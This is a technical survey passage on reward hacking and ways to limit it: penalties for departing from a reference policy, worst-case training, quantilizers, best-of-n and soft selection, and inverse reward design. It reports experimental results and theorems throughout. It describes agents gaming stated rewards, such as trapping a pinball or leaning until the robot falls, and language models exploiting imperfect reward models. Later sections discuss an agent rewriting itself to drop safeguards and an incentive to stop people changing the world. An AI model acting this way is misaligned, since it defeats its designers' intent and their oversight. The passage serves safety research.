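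Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness affects a broad family of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared. For any such penalty, some task has a policy that improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but not for a language model that acts over many turns or uses tools.

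They tested both kinds in five simulated tasks:

- *Traffic* is the fleet of self-driving cars.
- *Pandemic* sets lockdown rules, with a stated reward that omits the political cost.
- *Glucose* doses insulin for simulated patients, with a stated reward that puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health.
- *Tomatoes* is a grid on which a robot waters plants and gets a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.
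- *Chatbot* trains a language model on the scores of a small reward model, with a larger one supplying the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward for the chi-squared penalties. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
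| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the reference policy. The occupancy penalty improved on the reference policy in all five tasks, while the penalty on actions did not help in the pandemic and glucose tasks. For the chatbot, a KL penalty reached 16.81, slightly less than the chi-squared penalty. These results use the best penalty weight of those tried, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked by looking at the true reward, something a designer couldn't do. They also report that the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, so a designer would be more likely to guess a weight that works.

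In the pandemic task, the penalized agent closed only about a tenth of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that, in general, if the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the agent's performance poor too, while a weak one lets the agent exploit the errors in the stated reward.

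Sometimes no weight on the penalty for departing from the safe policy works. The weight has to be low enough for a policy trained on the true reward to outscore the safe policy, and high enough for it to outscore a policy that exploits the stated reward. No weight meets both conditions if the exploitative policy has a much higher stated reward than the policy trained on the true reward and is about as close to the safe policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared these three policies in four small grid tasks. With a chi-squared penalty and agents that occasionally acted at random, a suitable weight existed in 60, 40, 30 and 0 percent of the training runs for the four tasks.

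### Planning for the worst correlated reward

ORPO maximizes a lower bound on the true reward, but the bound isn't exact. Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against the exact worst case. Let $\rho = \mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the density ratio and $E = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\hat U]$ the agent's average stated reward. Solving their equations for the worst case gives

$$\hat V_{\text{worst}} \;=\; r\,\hat U \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{\rho - 1 - E\,\hat U}{\sqrt{\chi^2 - E^2}} .$$

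The numerator is the part of the agent's departure from the reference policy that the stated reward doesn't explain. The adversary lowers the true reward wherever the agent goes more often than the stated reward would account for, and raises it where the agent goes less often. Averaging over the agent's behavior gives the guarantee from the earlier discussion of correlation,

$$r\,E \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E^2} .$$

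Suppose that $r = 0.5$ and that two policies both raise the average stated reward by one standard deviation, so $E = 1$. A policy with $\chi^2 = 1.2$ has a guarantee of

$$0.5 - 0.866\times\sqrt{0.2} \;=\; +0.11 .$$

A policy with $\chi^2 = 2$ has a guarantee of $0.5 - 0.866 = -0.37$, so it may be worse than the reference policy. The divergence can't be less than $E^2 = 1$, and the guarantee is positive only when the divergence is below $4/3$, which leaves little room for departures from the reference policy that don't directly raise the stated reward.

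For the same two policies, the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues gives 0.10 and −0.45. The two bounds always have the same sign, because both are positive exactly when $E$ is positive and $E^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$. Both therefore guarantee that the same policies beat the reference policy, and the bounds differ only in size.

For a single decision, the gradual reweighting described earlier always meets this condition. With many situations, meeting it may be impossible, even when an improvement exists. Laidlaw and colleagues give a counterexample with $r = 0.5$ and three outcomes that are equally common under the reference policy. The agent chooses between two actions in two-thirds of runs and has no choice in the rest.

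| Outcome | Stated reward | True reward | Another possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second action | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| No choice | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Always taking the first action raises the average true reward from 0 to 0.67. But if the true reward is the one in the last column, which correlates equally well with the stated reward, the same policy lowers the average from 0 to −0.33. The correlation in that column comes entirely from runs where the agent has no choice. So a stated reward can correlate well with the true one because it tracks how lucky the agent's circumstances are, yet be useless for choosing between actions.

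Worst-case planning can also protect against rewards that no designer would have in mind. Liu and colleagues therefore add a linear variant, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can choose only the weights, which cannot be negative. The weights it chooses also show the designer which features are most exploitable.

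They ran their methods on the same five tasks. Rewards in the table are relative to the reference policy, which scores 0. The worst case uses a correlation fixed in advance for each task.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
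| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min agent had the better worst case in every task, usually by a wide margin, and gave up some true reward in three of them. However, every agent's worst case was negative, which is worse than copying the reference policy. Copying would score exactly 0 by this measure, whatever the true reward. Since the agent could have chosen the reference policy, training must have stopped well short of the best guarantee.

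The linear variant did better against its own, smaller set of rewards. Its worst case was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, compared with −0.69 and −2.41 for ORPO. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the features of the true reward, some of which the agent had not seen in training, the variant's worst cases dropped to −0.12 and −0.17. They didn't run the variant in the other three tasks, where the rewards had no suitable features.

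All these methods require a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result; the chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. The choice can affect whether the method works at all. In the tomato task, where the reference policy's unadjusted true reward is 5.96, training with $r = 0.4$ gave 8.24 and with $r = 0.7$ gave 0.16.

They suggest that a designer could estimate $r$ by having people rate some of the reference policy's behavior. Rare disasters can spoil this estimate, as they do the estimate of $k$. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the stated reward, but the sample misses a disaster that lowers the true reward by a million points and occurs once in a million steps, independently of the stated reward. The disaster raises the true reward's standard deviation to about 1,000, so the real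 correlation is about 0.0005.

The correlation doesn't limit hidden losses in states that the reference policy never visits. An agent that visits such states has an infinite chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, so in principle the penalty keeps it out. In practice, the penalty relies on a trained discriminator, which gives only a finite estimate of the density ratio. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's discriminator was undertrained and that the ORPO traffic agent spent about 0.04 percent of its time in state-action pairs absent from a sample of the reference policy's runs. Training the discriminator for longer halved this share, and the share was zero for their max-min agent.

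In the tomato task, the max-min agent still spent about 0.001 percent of its time in such pairs, and the worst-case figures in the table exclude this time.

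## Tests with human demonstrations and with language models

In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing them. The tasks came from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments, but Carey changed the rewards so that the stated reward left something out.

| Task | Recorded runs | Stated reward | True reward | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
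| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 per step | SARSA |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | 1 per step, plus distance moved | PPO |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus $\lambda$ times the share of time the ball is trapped | Rainbow |

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a finish line on the hill to its right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. In Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and keep it there by nudging the table, and $\lambda$ sets how much the designer dislikes this trick.

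The pinball runs came from an existing dataset of human play. Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper runs in about four hours. The paper lists 1,462 runs for Carey and 2,273 for the volunteer, which add up to 3,735, so one of its numbers must be wrong.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by stated reward, kept the top fraction $q$, and trained a neural network on them to predict the player's next move in each situation, a technique called behavioral cloning. The imitator was the same kind of network, trained on all the runs. The optimizers learned by trial and error from the stated reward alone, using three common reinforcement learning algorithms. Carey chose SARSA for Mountain Car because it could learn the task when given the true reward, so its failure with the stated reward was not just a failure to learn.

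All three optimizers gamed the stated reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the quantilizers got more true reward than the optimizer in every task.

They did less well against imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger $q$ barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, so plain copying beat the optimizer by even more. (The paper's text gives a range for $q$ of 0.125 to 0.5, but its results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.)

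Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where quantilizing has a guarantee, because the hidden reward there can't be positive. A guarantee only sets a lower limit on performance, so quantilizing can still help in a task without one. In Hopper, the players' runs with more forward lean tended to have a higher true reward, so choosing the runs with the most lean gave the network better examples to copy.

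Carey also warns that limited samples and imperfect copying can undermine the theoretical guarantee. With $q = 0.01$, the network had about 38 runs to learn from in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering $q$ didn't consistently raise even the stated score. Some of the best pinball runs may have scored well by luck, which the network can't reproduce by copying them.

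The Hopper quantilizer also departed from the theory in how it chose moves. Its networks predicted how likely the player was to push each joint forward, push it backward or leave it alone, and the robot made the average of the predicted moves. If players pushed a joint forward half the time and backward half the time, the robot left it still, which none of them had done. The robot also always made the same move in the same state, but a quantilizer's guarantee depends on randomizing. The best result in these experiments is therefore weak evidence for the guarantee.

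### Building a quantilizer from a language model

A language model can produce as many new samples as a designer wants, so a quantilizer built on one doesn't need behavioral cloning. The model's own distribution over answers serves as $D$, and a reward model or a checking program supplies $U$. The procedure for each prompt is:

1. Sample a batch of answers, score them, and find the score that separates the top fraction $q$ from the rest.
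2. Sample new answers, rejecting any that score below this threshold.
3. Return the first answer that passes.

This takes about $1/q$ new samples on average. The threshold must be set separately for each prompt because an easy question may get higher scores than a hard one.

A shortcut is to skip the new samples and return a random answer from the top of the batch. Suppose the program draws $M$ answers and keeps the best $j$. An answer $a$ appears in the batch $M\,D(a)$ times on average, and the program returns each copy with probability at most $1/j$. So

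$$S(a) \;\le\; \frac{M}{j}\,D(a).$$

The shortcut therefore obeys the same limit on the density ratio as a quantilizer with $q = j/M$, even when the batch is small.

With $j = 1$ and $M = n$, this is best-of-$n$ sampling. It gives any answer at most $n$ times as often as the original model does, just like a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. But the quantilizer gets higher scores on average. Let an answer's quantile be the share of the model's own answers that score below it. If there are no ties, the average quantile of the returned answer is

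$$1 - \frac{j+1}{2(M+1)} .$$

For best-of-$n$, this value is $n/(n+1)$. As the batch grows with $M/j$ fixed at $n$, the value approaches the quantilizer's $1 - 1/(2n)$. The table shows the values for a density ratio of at most 10.

| Answers sampled | Answers kept | Average quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (best-of-10) | 1 | 0.909 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.929 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.946 |
| Unlimited | Top tenth | 0.950 |

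*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-$n$ returns action $a$ with probability exactly $F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n$, where $F(a)$ is the chance that a sample scores no higher than $a$ and $F^-(a)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For the ten actions with $k = 0.5$ and no hidden benefits, the best choice is $n = 4$. The agent then takes action 10 about 34 percent of the time and guarantees 6.75, while the best quantilizer guarantees 7.33. Best-of-$n$ does worse because it favors action 10 most strongly and still sometimes takes poor actions.

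If the designer limits KL divergence instead of the density ratio, best-of-$n$ achieves a higher average quantile than a quantilizer. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$'s divergence from the original model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. With two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. For $n = 10$ the bound is 1.40 nats, compared with 2.30 for the quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. A quantilizer limited to 1.40 nats would need $q = 0.25$, which gives an average quantile of 0.88.

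In language model training, "rejection sampling" often refers instead to fine-tuning a model on its own top-scoring answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This is closer to Carey's cloning of the best runs. Both methods lose the exact limit on the density ratio because the trained model only approximates the examples it learned from.

### More samples with an imperfect score

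Drawing more samples always raises the expected score of the best one, but its true quality may fall. Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, best-of-$n$ falls short of a better policy with coverage $C$ by at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-$n$ can multiply the probability of a badly overrated answer by up to $n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 0.1 for a hundred samples and 0.9 for 8,192.

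In the worst case, even the best choice of $n$ leaves a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the linear ramp leaves one proportional to $\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues compared the two using Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with up to 8,192 samples per question. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-$n$ lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the original model, and the ramp raised it by 0.9 percent. With the two largest, best-of-$n$ did about as well as the ramp or slightly better, raising accuracy by 12.1 and 13.1 percent compared with 12.0 and 12.4.

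The comparison somewhat favors the ramp, because Huang and colleagues report the ramp's best setting but fix $n$ for best-of-$n$. They suspect the gap between the two methods is often small because each answer in these tests is either right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ does nearly as well as the ramp.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied robots in simulation. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions at a time. A second simulation predicted the result of each sequence and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot carried out the top-scoring sequence for five control steps and then chose again.

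The researchers deliberately added errors to the scoring simulation. In one version, the positions of objects were off by about 10 centimeters in each direction. In the others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The researchers then scored the chosen actions again with an accurate simulation.

Across 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of runs completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. An accurate simulation would have raised it to 49.8 percent. The imperfect score helped on average, but the robot did worse on some tasks. In one group of tasks that tested safety around people, where the arm was too responsive in the scoring simulation, safe completions fell from 82 to 70 percent as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. In a task with a frying pan, the predicted reward rose from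 0.12 to 0.20 while the accurate reward of the same actions stayed near zero. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases because they showed the problem clearly, so the cases don't indicate how common it is.

Discarding every candidate that looks unsafe does not solve this problem. Khattar and colleagues applied such a filter to the same saved decisions with different numbers of candidates. The robot's choice passed the filter but was unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates. Repeated choices add to the risk, because a run can include 40 decisions and the agent's density ratio can multiply at each one.

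### Softer selection

One remedy is soft best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ answers and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. The probability of picking each answer is proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$. A $\lambda$ of zero gives a random sample from the model, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-$n$. The density ratio is again at most $n$, as it is for any method that picks one of $n$ samples.

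Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing $n$ or $\lambda$. They also introduce best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-$n$ with a random number of samples. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for its average score, so it closely approximates the result of training with a KL penalty without requiring any training.

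HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection becomes greedier. The paper states this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its score is between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward under best-of-$n$ is then 0.30 with one sample, 0.39 with two, 0.03 with twenty and 0.63 with a thousand. The theorem does hold if true reward first rises and then falls as the score increases, which is the usual picture of reward hacking.

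In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score wrong only for the top 5 percent, where a higher score meant lower true quality. With about 50 samples or more, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ achieved an average true reward 10 percent higher than best-of-$n$. In another, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which supplied the true reward, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where best-of-$n$ eventually made answers worse, soft selection could keep the true reward at its peak. When a small reward model was wrong from the start, the best choice was to ignore it and sample from the original model.

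To find these settings, a designer needs some answers whose true reward is known. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the ratings from a better but more expensive judge. This helps with errors the judge can recognize, but the judge may also miss something the designer cares about.

Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on their robots with 75 candidates.

| Error in the scoring simulation | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft selection |
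|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Wrong object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The table uses a different degree of softness for each row, and no single value was best for all rows. In two rows, soft selection with a faulty simulation did slightly better than the 49.8 percent that hard selection achieved with an accurate one. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that the scoring rule, which looks only a few steps ahead, is a poor proxy for finishing the task safely.

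### Lower scores for unfamiliar answers

Soft selection treats two answers with the same score alike, even if one is ordinary and the other is bizarre. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower each answer's score according to how unfamiliar the answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from each answer's score and return the answer with the highest result.

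This is the optimizer's rule for actions with separate floors, with the penalty in place of $c(a)$. It would give a guarantee only if the reward model never overrated an answer by more than the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats best-of-$n$ in a simplified setting with linear rewards, but they don't show that real reward models meet this condition.

The language-model tests used a three-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 samples per question. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K training questions. Of the other two test sets, MATH-500 contains harder math problems and BigBench-Hard contains varied reasoning puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

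| Test | Reward model, peak | Reward model, 512 samples | With penalty, peak | With penalty, 512 samples | Penalty alone, 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, using the penalty alone to choose the most familiar answer worked better than combining it with the reward model's score. On BigBench-Hard, the highest-scoring of 512 answers was almost never correct.

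Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of a thousand, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also ignored the requested format, which typical answers follow. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Familiarity is a useful signal when most typical answers are sound, but it can't help detect a mistake the original model makes all the time.

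Accuracy also depended on what the small network was trained to predict. On GSM8K with 512 samples, Yu and colleagues reached 81.0 percent when it predicted the reward model's activity, but never more than 74.9 percent when it predicted the output of a randomly initialized network.

### Training against several reward models

A designer can also express uncertainty about the true reward as a short list of reward models and train a language model to do well under the worst of them. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use the objective

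$$\max_S\;\min_i\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_S[U_i] - \mathbb{E}_D[U_i]\Big\} \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,D),$$

where $U_1, U_2, \dots$ are the reward models on the list. Measuring each one's improvement over the original model removes any constant difference between their scores. If the list is too short, it may contain no good approximation of the true reward. If it is too varied, some model on it will penalize every change, and the trained model will stay close to the original.

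The method builds on DPO, but Fisch and colleagues show that DPO can reach its objective by giving nearly all the probability to answers that never appear in the training data. To avoid this, they first train an explicit reward model and then distill it into the language model, by adjusting the language model until, for every pair of answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\beta\,\log\frac{S(a)\,D(b)}{S(b)\,D(a)} \;=\; U(a) - U(b).$$

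A model that satisfies this for all pairs is the softmax that maximizes reward with a KL penalty.

With several reward models, the program matches whichever one is easiest to match and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. Fisch and colleagues justify this with a theorem that the best worst-case policy is optimal for one of the models on the list. The theorem holds in general only if the list also includes all weighted averages of its members. Suppose two answers are equally common, and one reward model gives a point to the first answer and the other to the second. The best worst-case policy is to change nothing, but this isn't optimal for either reward model, and optimizing for one makes the language model worse according to the other.

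The experiments test the method actually used, so the gap in the theorem doesn't affect them. Fisch and colleagues trained a language model to summarize online posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences standing in for the true reward. This reward model scored the longer summary higher in 61 percent of pairs whose lengths clearly differed. They then built misleading training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary was labeled better between 20 and 80 percent of the time. For each set, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

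When the longer summary won no more than half the time, distillation outperformed DPO, and using all five reward models generally worked best. When it won more than 60 percent of the time, distilling a single reward model was best. In a separate helpfulness test without an artificial bias, the model trained with several reward models beat the DPO model in 49.7 percent of comparisons and lost in 46.9 percent.

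The summary experiment was a favorable case because the researchers knew that length was the problem and chose reward models that disagreed about it. They also tried a list of versions of one reward model from different stages of its training, but this did not improve the results.

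## Whether planning for the worst case is justified

Quantilizing, KL penalties and training against several reward models all prepare an agent for the worst hidden reward in some set. But a hidden reward is usually the result of an oversight, so it isn't chosen in response to the agent's strategy. The agent may give up stated reward to guard against a loss that the action it would otherwise choose was unlikely to cause.

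In the ten-action example, suppose one action, equally likely to be any of the ten, has a hidden loss of 5. Every action then has an expected loss of 0.5, so always taking action 10 earns 9.5 on average. The best quantilizer, which picks among actions 8, 9 and 10, earns 8.5 on average.

Suppose instead that the loss is on action 10 with probability 8/15, on action 9 with probability 1/3 and on action 8 with probability 2/15. All three then have an expected true reward of 7.33, and no other action is worth more than 7, so no agent can expect to beat the quantilizer. Planning for the worst case is thus equivalent to holding a particular pessimistic belief, that defects cluster in the highest-scoring actions. This belief is partly justified. An action can score highly because it is good or because its score is wrong, so the top of a ranking tends to contain more than its share of overestimates.

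### If the designer knows how errors are distributed

Jeremy Gillen, who has worked on variations of quantilizing, points out that a designer who knew the distributions of the errors and the true rewards wouldn't need to randomize. The designer could instead calculate which percentile of the stated reward has the highest expected true reward, and always take an action at that percentile. Gillen adds that the calculated percentile can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions.

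Suppose true rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The stated reward is exactly right for 999 actions in a thousand, and for the remaining one it includes an error with a standard deviation of 10. The best choice is an action at about the 99.95th percentile of stated reward, where the stated reward is near 3.7 and the true reward averages 3.4. At higher stated rewards, actions with errors soon outnumber those without.

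A designer who thinks that only one score in 100,000 is faulty would choose an action with a stated reward near 4.7 and expect a true reward of about 4.5. If one score in a thousand is actually faulty, the true reward would average about 0.8. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ averages about 2.6 at the higher fault rate and 2.7 at the lower one, and the designer doesn't have to know which rate is correct.

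*AISC team report* (2023), by Gillen's group at the AI Safety Camp research program, works through similar cases. When the size of the error varies from action to action, the expected true reward can rise with the stated reward and then fall back toward the average. When the errors cluster around three different values, it rises and falls several times. The group concludes that maximizing expected reward is the best policy for an agent with ideal beliefs, but that real agents can only estimate those beliefs. An agent that relies on such estimates is again optimizing a proxy, now its own estimate of expected reward, so the original problem recurs.

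### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design is the best-known attempt to get such beliefs from the reward function itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the function the designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer chose a function that works well in the situations they had in mind, so it is weak evidence about what they want in other situations. Carey cites this work as a reason to want agents that perform well under a class of possible rewards.

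If $V$ is the true reward, the method assumes that the probability of the designer writing $U$ is

$$P(U\,|\,V) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_U}[V]\big),$$

where $\pi_U$ is the behavior that $U$ produces in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The agent starts with a prior distribution over true rewards and uses Bayes' rule to update it. One approximation is to pretend that the designer gave $\beta$ demonstrations of $\pi_U$ and apply inverse reinforcement learning to them.

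In the test, a robot had to reach a target on a grid while keeping off the grass. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target, but 5 percent of each test map was lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behavior in training, so training provided no evidence about whether lava was good or bad. A robot that took the stated reward literally might drive through it. The inverse reward design robot reliably avoided lava when its sensors identified each terrain directly. Both robots did worse when a classifier trained without lava first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target.

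Inferring which rewards are plausible isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut across it saves 3 points, and the robot considers every value from −10 to +10 equally likely for the lava. The average is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, maximizing expected reward over a set of candidates is the same as planning with their average, so the plan ignores the robot's uncertainty. Their robot instead samples candidate rewards from its updated beliefs and plans for the worst of them.

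So the Bayesian alternative also plans for the worst case, but over a set of rewards it has inferred. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists this as one way to make the agent cautious. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines separate reward functions written for separate environments. It plans with the average and states that this ignores the uncertainty.

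Planning for the worst candidate also requires a reference point. Without one, if the designer happens to describe an option by a list of zeros, its reward is zero under every candidate, and the robot chooses it over any alternative whose reward is below zero under even one candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the best was the robot's average behavior in training. With that reference point, the robot falls back on what it would have done in training, much as a quantilizer falls back on its teacher.

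Planning for the worst case makes the robot cautious about everything new, so it avoids lava but would also avoid a pot of gold. The method also can't work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward, which is hard to ensure when the designer has forgotten something.

### When every candidate is somewhat wrong

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, develops this last point in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* An average of several slightly wrong reward functions is another slightly wrong reward function, so it isn't clear that an agent could optimize it safely. The usual proofs that Bayesian methods work assume that one of the candidates is exactly right, but the world is far more complicated than any list of candidates an agent inside it could store.

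Even if the true reward is on the list, the other candidates combined can outweigh it. Suppose the agent gives the true reward a weight of 40 percent and two others 30 percent each, and plans are scored from 0 to 1 under each candidate.

| Plan | True reward (40%) | Second candidate (30%) | Third candidate (30%) | Weighted average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the two wrong candidates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
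| Satisfy the true reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The worst-case agent picks the compromise, whereas an agent that maximizes the average picks the first plan, which is worthless. Demski notes that the true reward is guaranteed to have some influence only if its weight is above one half.

Stuart Armstrong, whose proposals the essay criticizes, replies that this analysis leaves out what designers know about human values. If losing some key ingredient is a disaster, the true reward should drop steeply without it. In the table, changing the true reward of the first plan from 0 to −10 lowers its average to −3.4, and the agent rejects it. This works if the designer includes the steep drop in the candidates. Demski agrees that such information helps but doubts that it solves the whole problem.

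Another reply is that the agent should ask its designer whenever plausible candidate rewards disagree. That would remove much of the uncertainty, but questions take time and effort, and at some point another answer is no longer worth it. The agent then optimizes the remaining mixture of candidate rewards.

Other rules are compromises between averaging and planning for the worst case. Demski mentions raising each candidate's rating to the power of its weight and multiplying the results, so that a plan rated zero by any candidate scores zero overall. Alex Appel, who proved the Ball Theorem, showed that this rule too is equivalent to planning for the worst case over some set of utility functions, but doesn't know which set.

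Demski answers the objection that no real adversary exists by saying that the adversary is only a convenient way to require good results under every possibility in some range. But a designer still has to decide which possibilities to include. A designer who has good data on how errors vary with the stated reward should use it, and one who doesn't has to guess. With a quantilizer, the designer has to guess about $k$ instead of a whole distribution.

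### Whether an agent would keep randomizing

A second objection is that an agent able to rewrite itself might remove its own randomizing. Appel's proposition about ordinary utility functions, mentioned earlier, implies that a random choice can be optimal only if every action in the mixture is optimal. An agent that only wants a high $U$ and picks at random among actions 8, 9 and 10 gets an average $U$ of 9. It could get 10 by rewriting itself to always choose action 10. If this holds for every capable agent, no safety method based on sampling will last.

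Appel replies by changing what the agent values. Its goal becomes maximizing the worst case over a set of utility functions, which Appel calls an infrafunction. By that measure, always taking action 10 is worth 5 and the random choice is worth 7.33, so the agent has no reason to stop randomizing.

A complication arises after the agent makes its random draw. Suppose it rolls a die to choose among the three actions and gets action 8. If it looks only at what comes next, taking action 8 for certain guarantees just $8 - 5 = 3$, while rolling again guarantees 7.33, so it would always roll again and never act on the result.

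Appel's dynamic consistency theorem deals with this by changing how the agent updates its goal. For each utility function in the set, the agent also counts how well it would have done if things had gone differently. If it would have taken action 10 or 9 on the other rolls, obeying the die now gives a guarantee of

$$\frac{10+9+8}{3} - \frac{5}{3} \;=\; 7.33 .$$

Switching to action 10 means that the agent takes action 10 on two rolls out of three, so the guarantee is

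$$\frac{10+9+10}{3} - \frac{2\times 5}{3} \;=\; 6.33 .$$

The agent therefore follows the die. The theorem covers any sequence of observations. An agent that updates in this way does at least as well by the original goal as one that switches to any other goal. The drawback, which Appel acknowledges, is that the agent has to keep track of what it would have done in situations that never arose.

Gillen replies that this moves most of the difficulty into the assumed limit on the hidden loss. Given such a limit, an ordinary quantilizer that chooses a complete policy once is already stable. Any policies that build a harmful optimizer must be very rare in $D$, because otherwise the limit would be false. But the limit is hard to get, since simple distributions over policies may include many that build optimizers. A designer also can't easily establish it by experiment, because to estimate how safe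 the base behavior is, they would have to run it many times, including its most dangerous parts.

Gillen does think infrafunctions could help. A designer could draw simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and let the adversary do more damage outside them. The agent could then work out for itself that building an unfamiliar optimizer is risky. But this approach has a serious drawback, because an agent that judges whole histories this way also has an incentive to stop people from taking the world into unfamiliar territory.

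Appel's theorem answers the objection about randomizing. But it is about whether the agent would keep its goal, and a goal based on a false limit is as stable as one based on a true limit.

### An optimizer with a few bits of choice

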